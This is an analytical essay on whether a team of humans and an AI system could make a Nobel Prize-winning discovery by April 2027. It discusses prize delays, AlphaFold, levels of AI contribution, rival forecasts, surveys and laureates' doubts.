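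Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize for work from the 1990s, thinks AI will change what earns a Nobel Prize. Interviewed for the Times Higher Education article *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), he described the past as a world of scarcity, in which a new material with a remarkable property could open up a field and earn the prize. Once AI produces such results in large numbers, he expects the prizes to go to people who turn them into major changes in society. That would raise the standard for a Nobel-worthy discovery while a discovery from 2027 is still waiting for a prize.

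### AlphaFold, the fast case

The best evidence that AI can shorten the wait is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had been trying for about 50 years to predict the shape from the chain alone.

By most counts, the gap between AlphaFold's launch and its Nobel Prize was longer than the "mere two years" Grove refers to. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a protein prediction competition, announced that the second version of AlphaFold had closely matched laboratory results for most of the test proteins. DeepMind published the method in the journal Nature in July 2021. On 9 October 2024 the academy gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, three years and ten months after the CASP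 announcement and a little over three years after the paper. The gap was roughly two years only if counted from July 2022, when DeepMind released predictions for nearly every protein known to science. Counted from the first version, which entered the competition in 2018, it was almost six.

That is still very fast by modern standards. At the same speed, a discovery made in April 2027 would win in 2030 or 2031.

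AlphaFold had advantages that few discoveries share. Everybody in the field already agreed that the problem was important. CASP tested programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so nobody could tune a program to known answers. DeepMind then made the system free to use, and more than two million people had used it by the time of the prize. The "expert scrutiny" that the statutes require was mostly over within a day, and the "experience" took about three years.

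The other half of the same prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins, 21 years after he first did so in 2003. AI was not the only reason for Hassabis and Jumper's short wait, but a discovery that answers a famous question, passes an independent test and spreads immediately as software has a good chance of winning early.

### Proof of usefulness

Yaghi doubts that AI will generally make prizes come sooner, even though he told Grove that ChatGPT had helped to cut some of his laboratory's work from years to weeks. He argues that a Nobel Prize rewards something with the potential to benefit humankind, and that proving its usefulness to society "naturally takes time". Even if a technique immediately answers questions people have been asking for 30 years, he said, the committee still has to know that it is "not just a flash in the pan".

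The committees have trusted some results too early. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 medicine prize for showing that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, but later researchers found that it did not. Yet AlphaFold is almost exactly the case Yaghi described, a new technique for an old question, and its developers won a prize in less than four years. His argument is stronger for materials and medicines than for a program that researchers can download and use.

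His argument is about the date of the prize, which Clark left open. Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, addressed the discovery itself, telling Grove that a scientist has to recognise which findings are worthwhile and show how they will change science. He said some people came very close to a Nobel-winning discovery without seeing what they had. He compared them to the Vikings, who reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus and reported it at home, where it changed nothing.

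If Hell is right, an AI system could produce a prize-winning answer among thousands of others in April 2027 without anyone having made a discovery. The discovery would date from the day someone noticed the answer, understood it and confirmed it. Clark predicted that humans and AI would work together, so people could notice the answer, but they would also have to do so by his deadline. The deadline favours discoveries whose importance is obvious at once, such as the solution to a problem that a whole field has been working on.

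### Nobel-worthy and Nobel-winning

The press version of the forecast requires only a Nobel-worthy discovery, which experts can recognise long before it wins the prize. Their judgement is less reliable than an actual award, and there is some evidence on how much less reliable it is.

Other scientific awards are probably the best guide to whether a discovery merits a Nobel Prize. The Lasker Foundation honoured Deisseroth and Hegemann in 2021, together with the biochemist Dieter Oesterhelt. A year later, Deisseroth and Hegemann won Columbia University's Horwitz Prize with Gero Miesenböck. Columbia University's *Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Gero Miesenböck Awarded Horwitz Prize* describes how Miesenböck's group made genetically altered nerve cells fire in response to light in 2002. Both juries picked the discovery that later won the Nobel and two of its three laureates, but missed Nagel.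 That would be accurate enough for judging Clark's forecast, which doesn't depend on who receives the prize.

Columbia counts 108 Horwitz winners up to 2022, of whom 51 had gone on to win a Nobel Prize, and more may still do so. That is a remarkable record, but roughly half of the scientists picked by a careful jury did not have the prize, which is a reason to be cautious about calling a discovery "Nobel-level". The jury also usually had years of follow-up research to consider. An expert who reads a paper in the week it appears has far less evidence, so such early judgements are presumably right much less often.

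Citation counts are a poorer guide. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) points out that Nobel laureates have very high citation counts, but so do many scientists who never win. Papers that describe a useful method also attract far more citations than their importance as discoveries would suggest.

*Citation network centrality* (2019) tested this. It selected twelve candidates for the physics prize in 2019 or later from a list of highly cited researchers, but none of the 2019 winners were on the list. The list covered papers from 2006 to 2016, while the winners had done their crucial work in the 1990s or earlier. One of them, James Peebles, came 11th in a revised ranking produced after the academy had announced the result.

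Citations used to be better at predicting Nobel Prize winners. In the first half of the twentieth century, physics and chemistry laureates typically reached their highest citation rank around the year of their prize, according to *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*. Both fields have since grown and split into specialities, each with its own highly cited leaders, so a few obvious candidates no longer stand out by citations. Citations were even less useful for predicting winners in medicine.

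Nominations come from qualified scientists and start within a year or two of a discovery, but the public can't use them to judge the forecast soon, because the Nobel Foundation keeps them secret for at least 50 years. If somebody nominates an April 2027 discovery for the 2028 prize, the public will not be able to confirm the nomination before 2078.

A discovery as clear as AlphaFold would win other awards much sooner than a Nobel Prize. Hassabis and Jumper won a Breakthrough Prize, a science award funded by technology billionaires, in September 2022 and a Lasker Award in 2023. The Breakthrough Prize came less than two years after the competition result. At that pace, the first serious evidence that a discovery from April 2027 was likely to win a Nobel Prize would come in early 2029.

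## How much would the AI have to contribute?

Clark's forecast requires an AI system to be on the team that makes a Nobel Prize-winning discovery, but he did not say what the system has to do there. If sorting a laboratory's data is enough, the forecast is very likely to come true, since AI already does that job in much of science. The forecast is far bolder than its wording suggests if the AI has to run the whole investigation.

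Researchers have proposed several scales for how much an AI contributes to research. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a tool, through a consultant and a collaborator, to an expert that leads the work while people help. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) sorts research by who controls it, who carries it out and who checks the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses six levels, from a program that only does the calculations people ask for to one that picks its own scientific problems.

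All three scales measure autonomy, meaning how little people intervene. King points out that autonomy is separate from importance. Even a system confined to one narrow question may make a major discovery. The forecast is about a single discovery, so it makes more sense to ask what the AI added to it. There are roughly five possibilities.

### Five levels of contribution

The lowest level is data analysis. Francis Halzen, the 2026 physics laureate, proposed using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, for it in a 1991 paper, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nobel de Física Francis Halzen foi um pioneiro no uso da IA* (2026). His team used them only occasionally until much more powerful ones arrived a few years ago. He said the Milky Way began to show up in the data only then.

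The Milky Way's neutrinos were hard to detect because IceCube, the detector at the South Pole, records about 100 million muons for every neutrino from space. Muons are particles that form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. The Earth blocks muons from the northern sky but not from the southern sky, where most of the galaxy's neutrinos should come from. Physicists therefore looked for cascades, short bursts of light that are easier to tell apart from muons but show less precisely where the neutrino came from.

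In *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane* (2023), the IceCube Collaboration used neural networks to pick out the cascades and help reconstruct their directions. The networks needed only milliseconds per event, so the physicists could apply a sophisticated filter early, before cruder ones had removed the weaker signals. They kept 59,592 events from ten years of data, compared with 1,980 from seven years in the previous search. Only about 7% of those events were neutrinos from space, but that was enough to show an excess along the Milky Way at 4.5 sigma, whereas earlier searches had found nothing significant. Random background would produce an excess that strong less than once in 100,000 tries.

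According to *Searches for Galactic Neutrinos with the IceCube Neutrino observatory* (2024), the new selection was equivalent to about 75 years of observing with the old one. Physicists had predicted that the Milky Way emits neutrinos long before, so the idea did not come from the networks. Halzen's Nobel Prize is for the earlier discovery of neutrinos from far outside the solar system, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences does not mention AI in its announcement.

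A specialised predictor such as AlphaFold does more, because its output can itself be a scientific result. But King notes that people choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success for such a program.

The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold is also an imperfect precedent for Clark's forecast, because the academy honoured the program's creators for building it rather than for a discovery they made with it. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* similarly distinguishes prizes for the science behind AI from prizes for science done by AI. A biologist who used AlphaFold to find the cause of a disease would fit Clark's description better than AlphaFold's creators do.

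At the next level, the AI is an adviser that suggests hypotheses or experiments, and people decide which ones to try. Omar Yaghi used ChatGPT this way to improve his crystals. James Zou's group at Stanford built a system that takes a published paper and its data and looks for things the authors missed. In one case it found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell up as they die.

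At a higher level of contribution, a model supplies the decisive idea or proof, as GPT-5.2 did with the gluon formula. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes another case, a theorem about the equations for a plasma (a gas of charged particles). Google's Gemini produced the proof, and Anthropic's Claude Code helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The paper describes the human's role as "verifier rather than creator". *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that, on a difficult open problem, the AI similarly did much more of the discovering, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result.

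At the top level, a system runs the whole inquiry. The closest early example is Adam, a robot scientist that King and his colleagues built to study yeast. Yeast has enzymes that biologists know must exist but cannot match to a gene. Adam proposed matches, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each match. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. But its creators had chosen the organism, the kind of question and the form an answer could take. King wrote in August 2026 that no existing system matched the breadth and independence of a first-rate human scientist.

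### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The best-known goal for the top level is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, chief executive of Sony AI, proposed in 2016. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he defines it as developing AI scientists that can autonomously do research, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The system must make discoveries at scale with a high degree of autonomy, choose its research topics strategically and be able to explain to others why its findings matter.

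Despite that definition, Kitano treats the prize as a symbol of the work's quality. King, who helps to organise the challenge, says that an actual Nobel Prize is not required. He would want the system to contribute the decisive idea and to succeed on more than one problem, not just in "one striking demonstration". He would also want other scientists to replicate or verify the result.

Clark's forecast is easier to meet than the challenge in most respects, because it needs only one discovery, people can do much of the work, and the AI doesn't have to repeat its success. But the forecast requires an actual prize, which the challenge does not, so either could be met without the other.

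*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that is closer to Clark's wording. The test is whether an autonomous agent "or a hybrid human-agent team" can make a discovery worthy of the prize. But the agent is also expected to find the gap in existing knowledge, form the hypothesis and design a new experimental method, none of which Clark's forecast required.

### What makes it a team

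Clark referred to "a team of humans and an AI system". Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which draws on the Guardian, says that the system "will work with humans". Both phrases suggest that the AI would participate in the research, rather than just being a tool the discovery depended on, as a microscope might be.

Clark talked about AI in the same way elsewhere in the lecture. In the printed version, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he calls the systems he uses "deep intellectual partners" and "virtual employees". In his example of nine agents working under one researcher, the agents did the research.

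One reasonable test is whether a person who had made the same contribution would count as a colleague on the project. The physicists who designed IceCube's neural networks clearly would, but the networks themselves worked more like an extremely good filter. Another test is whether the team needed the AI to make the discovery at about the time it did. This isn't enough by itself, because the IceCube team needed the networks but also needed the ice. The first test isn't enough either, since a chatbot can offer a clever suggestion that the team had already thought of. A fair reading of Clark's forecast is that the AI's contribution must pass both tests.

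| Level | Example | Fits "a team of humans and an AI system"? |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | IceCube's neutrinos from the Milky Way | Only on a very loose reading |
| Specialised predictor | AlphaFold | Doubtful, unless scientists use its predictions to discover something else |
| Adviser on experiments | Yaghi's crystals | Yes, if the advice changed the outcome |
| Decisive idea or proof | The gluon formula | Yes |
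| Whole inquiry | Adam, on a small scale | Yes, if people still set the direction or check the result |

Another problem with the loosest reading is that teams had met its low bar before Clark spoke. The IceCube result dates from 2023, and AlphaFold's creators had their Nobel Prize by then. Grove describes AI as having already been involved in prize-winning discoveries. Clark presented his prediction as something new that would happen by April 2027, so he presumably had a higher bar in mind.

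The bar can also be set too high. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that a sceptic can describe every joint discovery as the work of humans "using AI as a tool". In April 2026 the paper could still report no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery alone, apart from searches in narrow domains. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture followed a month later. But the sceptic's standard would make Clark's forecast impossible to fulfil at any level of ability, because it would credit the AI only for work done alone, and the forecast is about a discovery made by humans and AI together.

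At the upper end of AI involvement, people would need to do little for the forecast to come true. Clark described staff at Anthropic moving into a "verification layer" that checks the work of AI systems, and said that humans often slow the systems down. A discovery in which people only chose the problem and confirmed the answer would fit that description. If nobody took part at all, the forecast would be wrong as literally worded, but few people would take that as a sign that Clark had overestimated AI.

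### The chance of at least one discovery

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of level matters. It is this reference's own arithmetic, not an estimate by Clark or anyone else. Suppose that scientists make three discoveries a year that will eventually win a science Nobel, about one for each prize. Let f be the share of them in which AI contributed at the chosen level. The average number of qualifying discoveries is then 3f a year. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is exp(−3f), so the chance of at least one is

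1 − exp(−3f)

For April alone, the exponent is a twelfth as large.

| Share with an AI contribution (f) | At least one in a year | At least one in April alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 20% |

The chance over a full year passes 50% when f is about 0.23. The forecast is therefore less extravagant than it sounds, because AI would need to contribute to only just under a quarter of prize-winning discoveries for it to be more likely true than false. The period from the lecture to the end of April 2027 is slightly shorter than a year, which lowers the figures by only one or two percentage points. Taking "in April" literally lowers them far more, and the forecast would then probably fail even if AI contributed to nine in ten prize-winning discoveries.

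Nobody knows f. It could already be high for data analysis, since Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American in 2025 that she had seen AI help with almost every step of the discovery process. It is surely lower for decisive ideas, and past prizes don't help much in estimating it because they were mostly for work done before such AI existed.

Being unsure about f also lowers the odds. If f is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, putting the average of those values into the formula gives 56%, but the correct answer is 46%, the average of the formula's results for the two values.

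The other assumptions are weak too. Three discoveries a year is a rough average, and one prize may honour several pieces of work, as the 2026 chemistry prize did. With six a year, the most the three prizes can honour, the chance for f = 0.2 rises from 45% to 70%. The limit on prizes also applies only to the year of the award, so if 2026 and 2027 turn out to be exceptionally good years for science, they could supply far more than their share of future winners.

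Discoveries may also come in bunches, for example because a new model makes several old problems solvable at once. For the same average number of discoveries, bunching makes a year with no discoveries more likely. Many discoveries, including Halzen's, also happen over too long a period to assign neatly to any 12 months, and the AI may have contributed to only one stage.

### Finding out what the AI did

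The prize announcement will probably not settle whether the AI contributed enough, so anyone judging the forecast would need other evidence. The academy's announcement for Halzen, for example, describes his vision and leadership but does not mention software.

The best evidence of the AI's contribution would be a log of the work. King wants a record of who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, dealt with failures, chose the analysis and interpreted the result. Ideally the team would write down the question, the system's set-up and the information available to it before anyone knows the answer. King also wants each human action weighted by its importance, since replacing a bottle of chemicals matters less than having the crucial insight. He warns against crediting a system with autonomy when experts have quietly repaired its reasoning.

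Such logs are most useful when the AI did its work in writing. A saved conversation can show whether a formula first appeared in the model's answer or in the scientist's question, but not what the scientist was already thinking. A company may refuse to publish the conversation, and a team that does not expect to win a Nobel Prize may not keep its logs for the 20 years the prize can take.

Author statements are easier to get. In the plasma paper, the mathematician did not find Gemini "terribly useful" after it had supplied the initial proof, and this frankness makes the credit for the proof more believable. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini, tackled four Erdős problems autonomously and a generalised one semi-autonomously, with human collaborators. Labels like these help, but an AI company gains from making its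 model's part sound large, while a scientist who hopes for a prize may prefer to make it sound small. A statement is therefore more convincing when people with different interests agree on it.

The third method is to try to reproduce the result without the model. IceCube comes close to a natural experiment, because physicists had already searched for the Milky Way with older methods and the same detector. IceCube's *Our galaxy seen through a new lens* (2023) credits machine learning with "the final breakthrough" and quotes one of the lead analysts as saying the search was three times more sensitive than the previous one. The new search also used ten years of data instead of seven, but the sensitivity of this kind of search typically grows with the square root of observing time, so the extra data would improve it by only about a fifth. The better methods must therefore account for most of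 the gain.

An idea is much harder to remove than a filter, because scientists can't unlearn the answer. A team that hasn't seen the solution could try the problem, but few good scientists would spend years on that. Testing whether the model needed the team's hints is easier. Researchers can give it the original question without them, and if it finds the answer again, the hints were not essential. But a newer model may have learned the published answer in training, so the test needs the original version, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

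Comparing the team with the humans alone is the right test for Clark's forecast, though not a very demanding one. King cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better by itself, the people or the AI. So a human–AI team could make a prize-winning discovery that the AI would have made more quickly alone, and the forecast would still come true.

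### Could an AI receive the prize?

Only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for Nobel Prizes, according to Scientific American, and in practice the science prizes go to individuals. An AI could not receive one unless the rules changed.

Nobel laureates disagree about whether an AI should win the prize. Brian Schmidt (physics, 2011) and Craig Mello (medicine, 2006) discussed the question in Seoul in September 2026, according to the Korean newspaper article *노벨상 석학들이 본 AI시대* (유, 2026). Schmidt said no, though he expected science to enter a completely different era if AI could ask questions and pursue them. He also argued that responsibility lies with the people who use AI, not with the AI. Mello asked why an AI should not win, given that the prize celebrates discoveries. If a breakthrough led to a drug that freed people from suffering, he said, it would be a victory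 for both humanity and AI.

Mello and Schmidt could agree on every fact about a discovery and still give different answers, because Mello looks at what was found, while Schmidt's remarks on responsibility suggest that a laureate should be able to answer for the work. Schmidt's view is closer to current practice, in which a named person gives a lecture and accepts the medal. Walter Gilbert, a 1980 chemistry laureate, doubts for more practical reasons that an AI could win without major human help. He told Grove that some of what the models produce is made up or wrong.

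Clark's forecast does not depend on who is right, but the Nobel rules could still affect it. The committee has to find a person to honour, which is easy when scientists chose the problem and a model got them past one difficult step. When the AI has done nearly everything, the candidates are the person who prompted the model and the people who built it, and neither has an obvious claim to the discovery. Kitano expected this difficulty and suggested treating his challenge as practically achieved once the Nobel committee has to worry about who the recipient is. A discovery may therefore have a better chance of a prize if the AI contributed a decisive part than if it did almost all the work.

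## Did other forecasters and scientists expect it so soon?

Few people have publicly named a date as early as April 2027. But most of the later dates are for harder events, usually an AI making a discovery on its own or winning the prize itself, so they don't necessarily conflict with Clark's forecast.

### What the other dates refer to

Kitano's target year for the Nobel Turing Challenge is 2050, and the challenge requires an AI scientist that works with little or no human help. King told Scientific American in October 2025 that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. The shorter estimate gives 2035, eight years after Clark's date. But King was talking about the AI's own abilities, so his estimate doesn't rule out a human team making such a discovery with a good model in 2027.

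Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, gave the same magazine a much earlier date, saying that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He thought the most promising areas were materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. His lab wants to build models that ask their own questions and run their own experiments. His forecast therefore gives AI a larger role than Clark's does, but it does not require a committee to award the prize.

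In June 2026, the median answer to *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was June 2039, from 70 forecasters. They put a 25% chance on a date before late November 2029 and another 25% on a date after 2081, a range so wide that the median is not very informative. The question also asks about the award, which comes years after the discovery. If an AI won in 2039 after a wait of 12 years, which is short by modern standards, it would have made its discovery in 2027.

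OpenAI's expectations are easier to compare with Clark's because they are about discoveries. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. The company was "pretty confident" that it would have systems capable of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, but said it could be wrong. If the AI has to supply the significant part of the discovery, OpenAI's date is at least eight months later than Clark's. But the prediction for 2026 has already proved too cautious, since few mathematicians would call the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture very small. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

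Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, reports that he expects it within two to three years. Earlier in the year he had expected three to five. He has also proposed a test for AGI. In the version in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

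Either version requires the AI to come up with a radical new idea alone, which is much more than Clark's forecast requires. The Nobel committee also uses a different standard. Einstein won his prize chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect, one of his 1905 discoveries, and never won one for general relativity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a bolder forecast than Clark, his co-founder. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

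| Forecast | What has to happen | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | Humans and an AI make a discovery that later wins a Nobel | April 2027 | None |
| Kitano, 2016 | A highly autonomous AI makes Nobel-level discoveries | 2050 | None, as it is a goal |
| King, October 2025 | AI becomes good enough to win Nobels | 2035 to 2075 | "Almost certain" eventually |
| Rodriques, October 2025 | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 | "At the latest" |
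| Metaculus, June 2026 | An AI wins a Nobel | June 2039 | Median; middle half of the forecast runs from 2029 to 2081 |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI can make "more significant discoveries" | 2028 and beyond | "Pretty confident" |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognition | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | None |

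### Experts, staff and the public

The survey question closest to Clark's forecast comes from the Anthropic Institute, which Clark runs. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff.

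A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), explains that respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The question was only about what would be technically possible. Adults could also answer "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Between 12% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, so counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

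These percentages are the share of people who answered "yes", not probabilities. A person who is certain and a person who thinks it slightly more likely than not both count as one "yes", so 91% of staff could agree while most of them had serious doubts. Someone who answers "yes" for 2030 also does not necessarily expect it by April 2027.

But staff and public were answering about the same event, so their disagreement is real, and it is mostly about the future. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thinks that today's AI can design, run and publish a scientific study as a professional would. For 2027, the figures are nine in ten staff and 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to the best models explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about the present. Experience does seem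 to explain some of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff.

Public opinion is moving towards the staff's. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when Morning Consult polled another 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Earlier that month, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. That may have changed some minds, though most people don't follow mathematics news closely.

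Progress on those same problems had already come sooner than a panel of experts expected. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) collected forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This question is closer to Clark's than most because it counts AI's help. If the yearly chance stays the same until AI succeeds, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. AI succeeded in less than one year. Events with a 6% chance do occur, so one surprise doesn't prove that the panel is badly calibrated, but the obvious explanation is that most of these experts expected much slower progress.

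*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of the panel that closed nine days before Clark's lecture. Both the experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected AI to have a bigger impact by 2040 than they had the previous summer. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops cancer cures by itself. The scenario also includes prize-worthy novels, so an expert could reject it and still accept Clark's forecast. A commenter also argued that the post had misreported the answers to this question.

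*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the figure came from 250 people who were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Someone who thought AI would bring it forward by six months would be in the 98%, so the figure doesn't help in judging whether a particular kind of discovery will happen by April.

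### Can a model find something new?

At a summit in Dubai in early 2026, the physicist Duncan Haldane, a 2016 laureate, said large language models are "basically just telling you about stuff that's already known" because they learn from what people have published (Kumar, 2026, *Nobel laureates in Dubai*). Roger Kornberg, who won the 2006 chemistry prize, agreed that existing knowledge limits AI, while discovery often involves something outside that knowledge.

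Haldane and Clark really do disagree. If models can only repeat, a team gains an excellent librarian and nothing more.

The results of 2026 make Haldane's version very hard to defend. Nobody had published the general gluon formula or a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, so no model could have looked them up. Another example came in September from Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist. He had heard some well-informed people insist that language models would never do impressive work in physics and others that superintelligence was a few years away, so he challenged AI companies with a calculation he knew was hard from his old field. Claude beat the challenge within a month, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* on Anthropic's website.

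Von Hippel chose a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle, because he thought it easier to judge how hard a computation is than how hard an idea is to find. Claude's answer was new, but the task didn't require a new kind of physics. The result therefore doesn't rule out a more careful version of the doubt, that models can combine and extend known methods but can't produce an original concept. That doubt matters much less for Clark's forecast, since the humans on the team can supply the concept.

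A related criticism is that models imitate results without grasping the principle behind them. Scientific American describes a model that could predict a planet's orbit but could not recover the laws of physics that govern it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that models lack the experience of the world that people use to work out such principles. Results in mathematics are poor evidence against him, because mathematics does not require that kind of experience. He supports the claim that AI can accelerate science, but regards as hype the claim that a machine will make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. Clark's forecast does not contradict him, because it is about a discovery made by humans and AI together.

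Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, which completed individual scientific tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects, from idea to final report, only 1% of the time. A gap this large can arise because errors compound across steps. If a project has 13 steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it will get all of them right about 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole project about half the time. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but this calculation helps explain why full autonomy can look hopeless until shortly before it works. A team of humans and AI can do well much earlier because a person who notices a failed step can repair it.

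### Errors, accidents and fashions

Walter Gilbert's complaint about made-up or wrong results could refer to the scientific papers that models scrape or to what the models produce from them. Either can mislead a team, especially if people take the results as absolute truth, as Gilbert told Grove they do.

This objection is now much weaker in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line, even if the model made mistakes while finding it. In a laboratory, somebody still has to do the experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that surveyed more than 600 scientists, found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for checking AI output. So AI can give a team more good ideas than it has time to test, along with more bad ones. The same scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of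 that time on more research, so they may have time for some of the checking.

Gilbert also argues that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something "you did not expect". Haldane said much the same, and thought it "not at all clear" that AI could make accidental discoveries. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to answer this objection, because proving a theorem doesn't involve finding an unexpected experimental result. There are signs that AI can find things people weren't looking for, such as the swelling immune cells that James Zou's system found in published data, but that finding is far from a Nobel-winning discovery.

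Some winners don't need an accident, though. Francis Halzen got the result he had hoped for after decades of work, and AlphaFold answered a long-standing question in biology. And if an accident happens to a human member of the team, an AI that helps explain it has still contributed to the discovery.

Gilbert also fears that researchers who rely on the same models will converge on the same narrow questions. Young scientists at the Lindau meeting of laureates, where Grove interviewed him, shared the concern. One from Ukraine said that some felt pressure to test AI-generated hypotheses instead of taking riskier approaches. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists could begin to "produce more but understand less". Yaghi answered that complacent scientists will stay complacent and creative ones will stay creative. This seems to overlook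 the pressure from supervisors and funders, which affects creative people too.

But narrowing is a problem for science as a whole over many years, and Clark's forecast requires only one discovery. If hundreds of teams with similar models work on the same famous question, someone is more likely to answer it by April, even if science is worse off overall.

Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 chemistry prize, is the laureate whose account best fits Clark's. He told Grove in July 2026 that AI had gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a PhD student and then a postdoc, and that Claude Code was now "equivalent to a colleague". He expects robots to do all experiments in less than ten years. His ranking is only his impression, and making a prize-winning discovery takes much more than being a good colleague. But his evidence will go out of date more slowly than Haldane's and Downey's,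 because he is describing how fast AI is improving and they were describing the models of a particular moment.

### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic gains from dramatic forecasts. TecnoAndroid notes that the company sells Claude in a market where valuations depend heavily on what people expect AI to do, and that its staff survey therefore measures conviction and a shared culture. Willison made a similar point about Clark's earlier predictions. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and that nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires. On that headcount, only about a quarter of the staff answered the August poll, and they may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.

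Criticism increased around the share sale. In a promotional video, Amodei said he believed that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be things of the past in less than a decade. According to Alto Adige's *Ricercatori scettici sugli ambiziosi programmi scientifici di Anthropic*, which draws on a report in Nature, many researchers and entrepreneurs in the field consider that timetable impossible. Ramesh (2026) also covers doubts about the timetable in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. Clark's forecast is easier to meet than Amodei's because a discovery doesn't have to pass clinical trials by the deadline.

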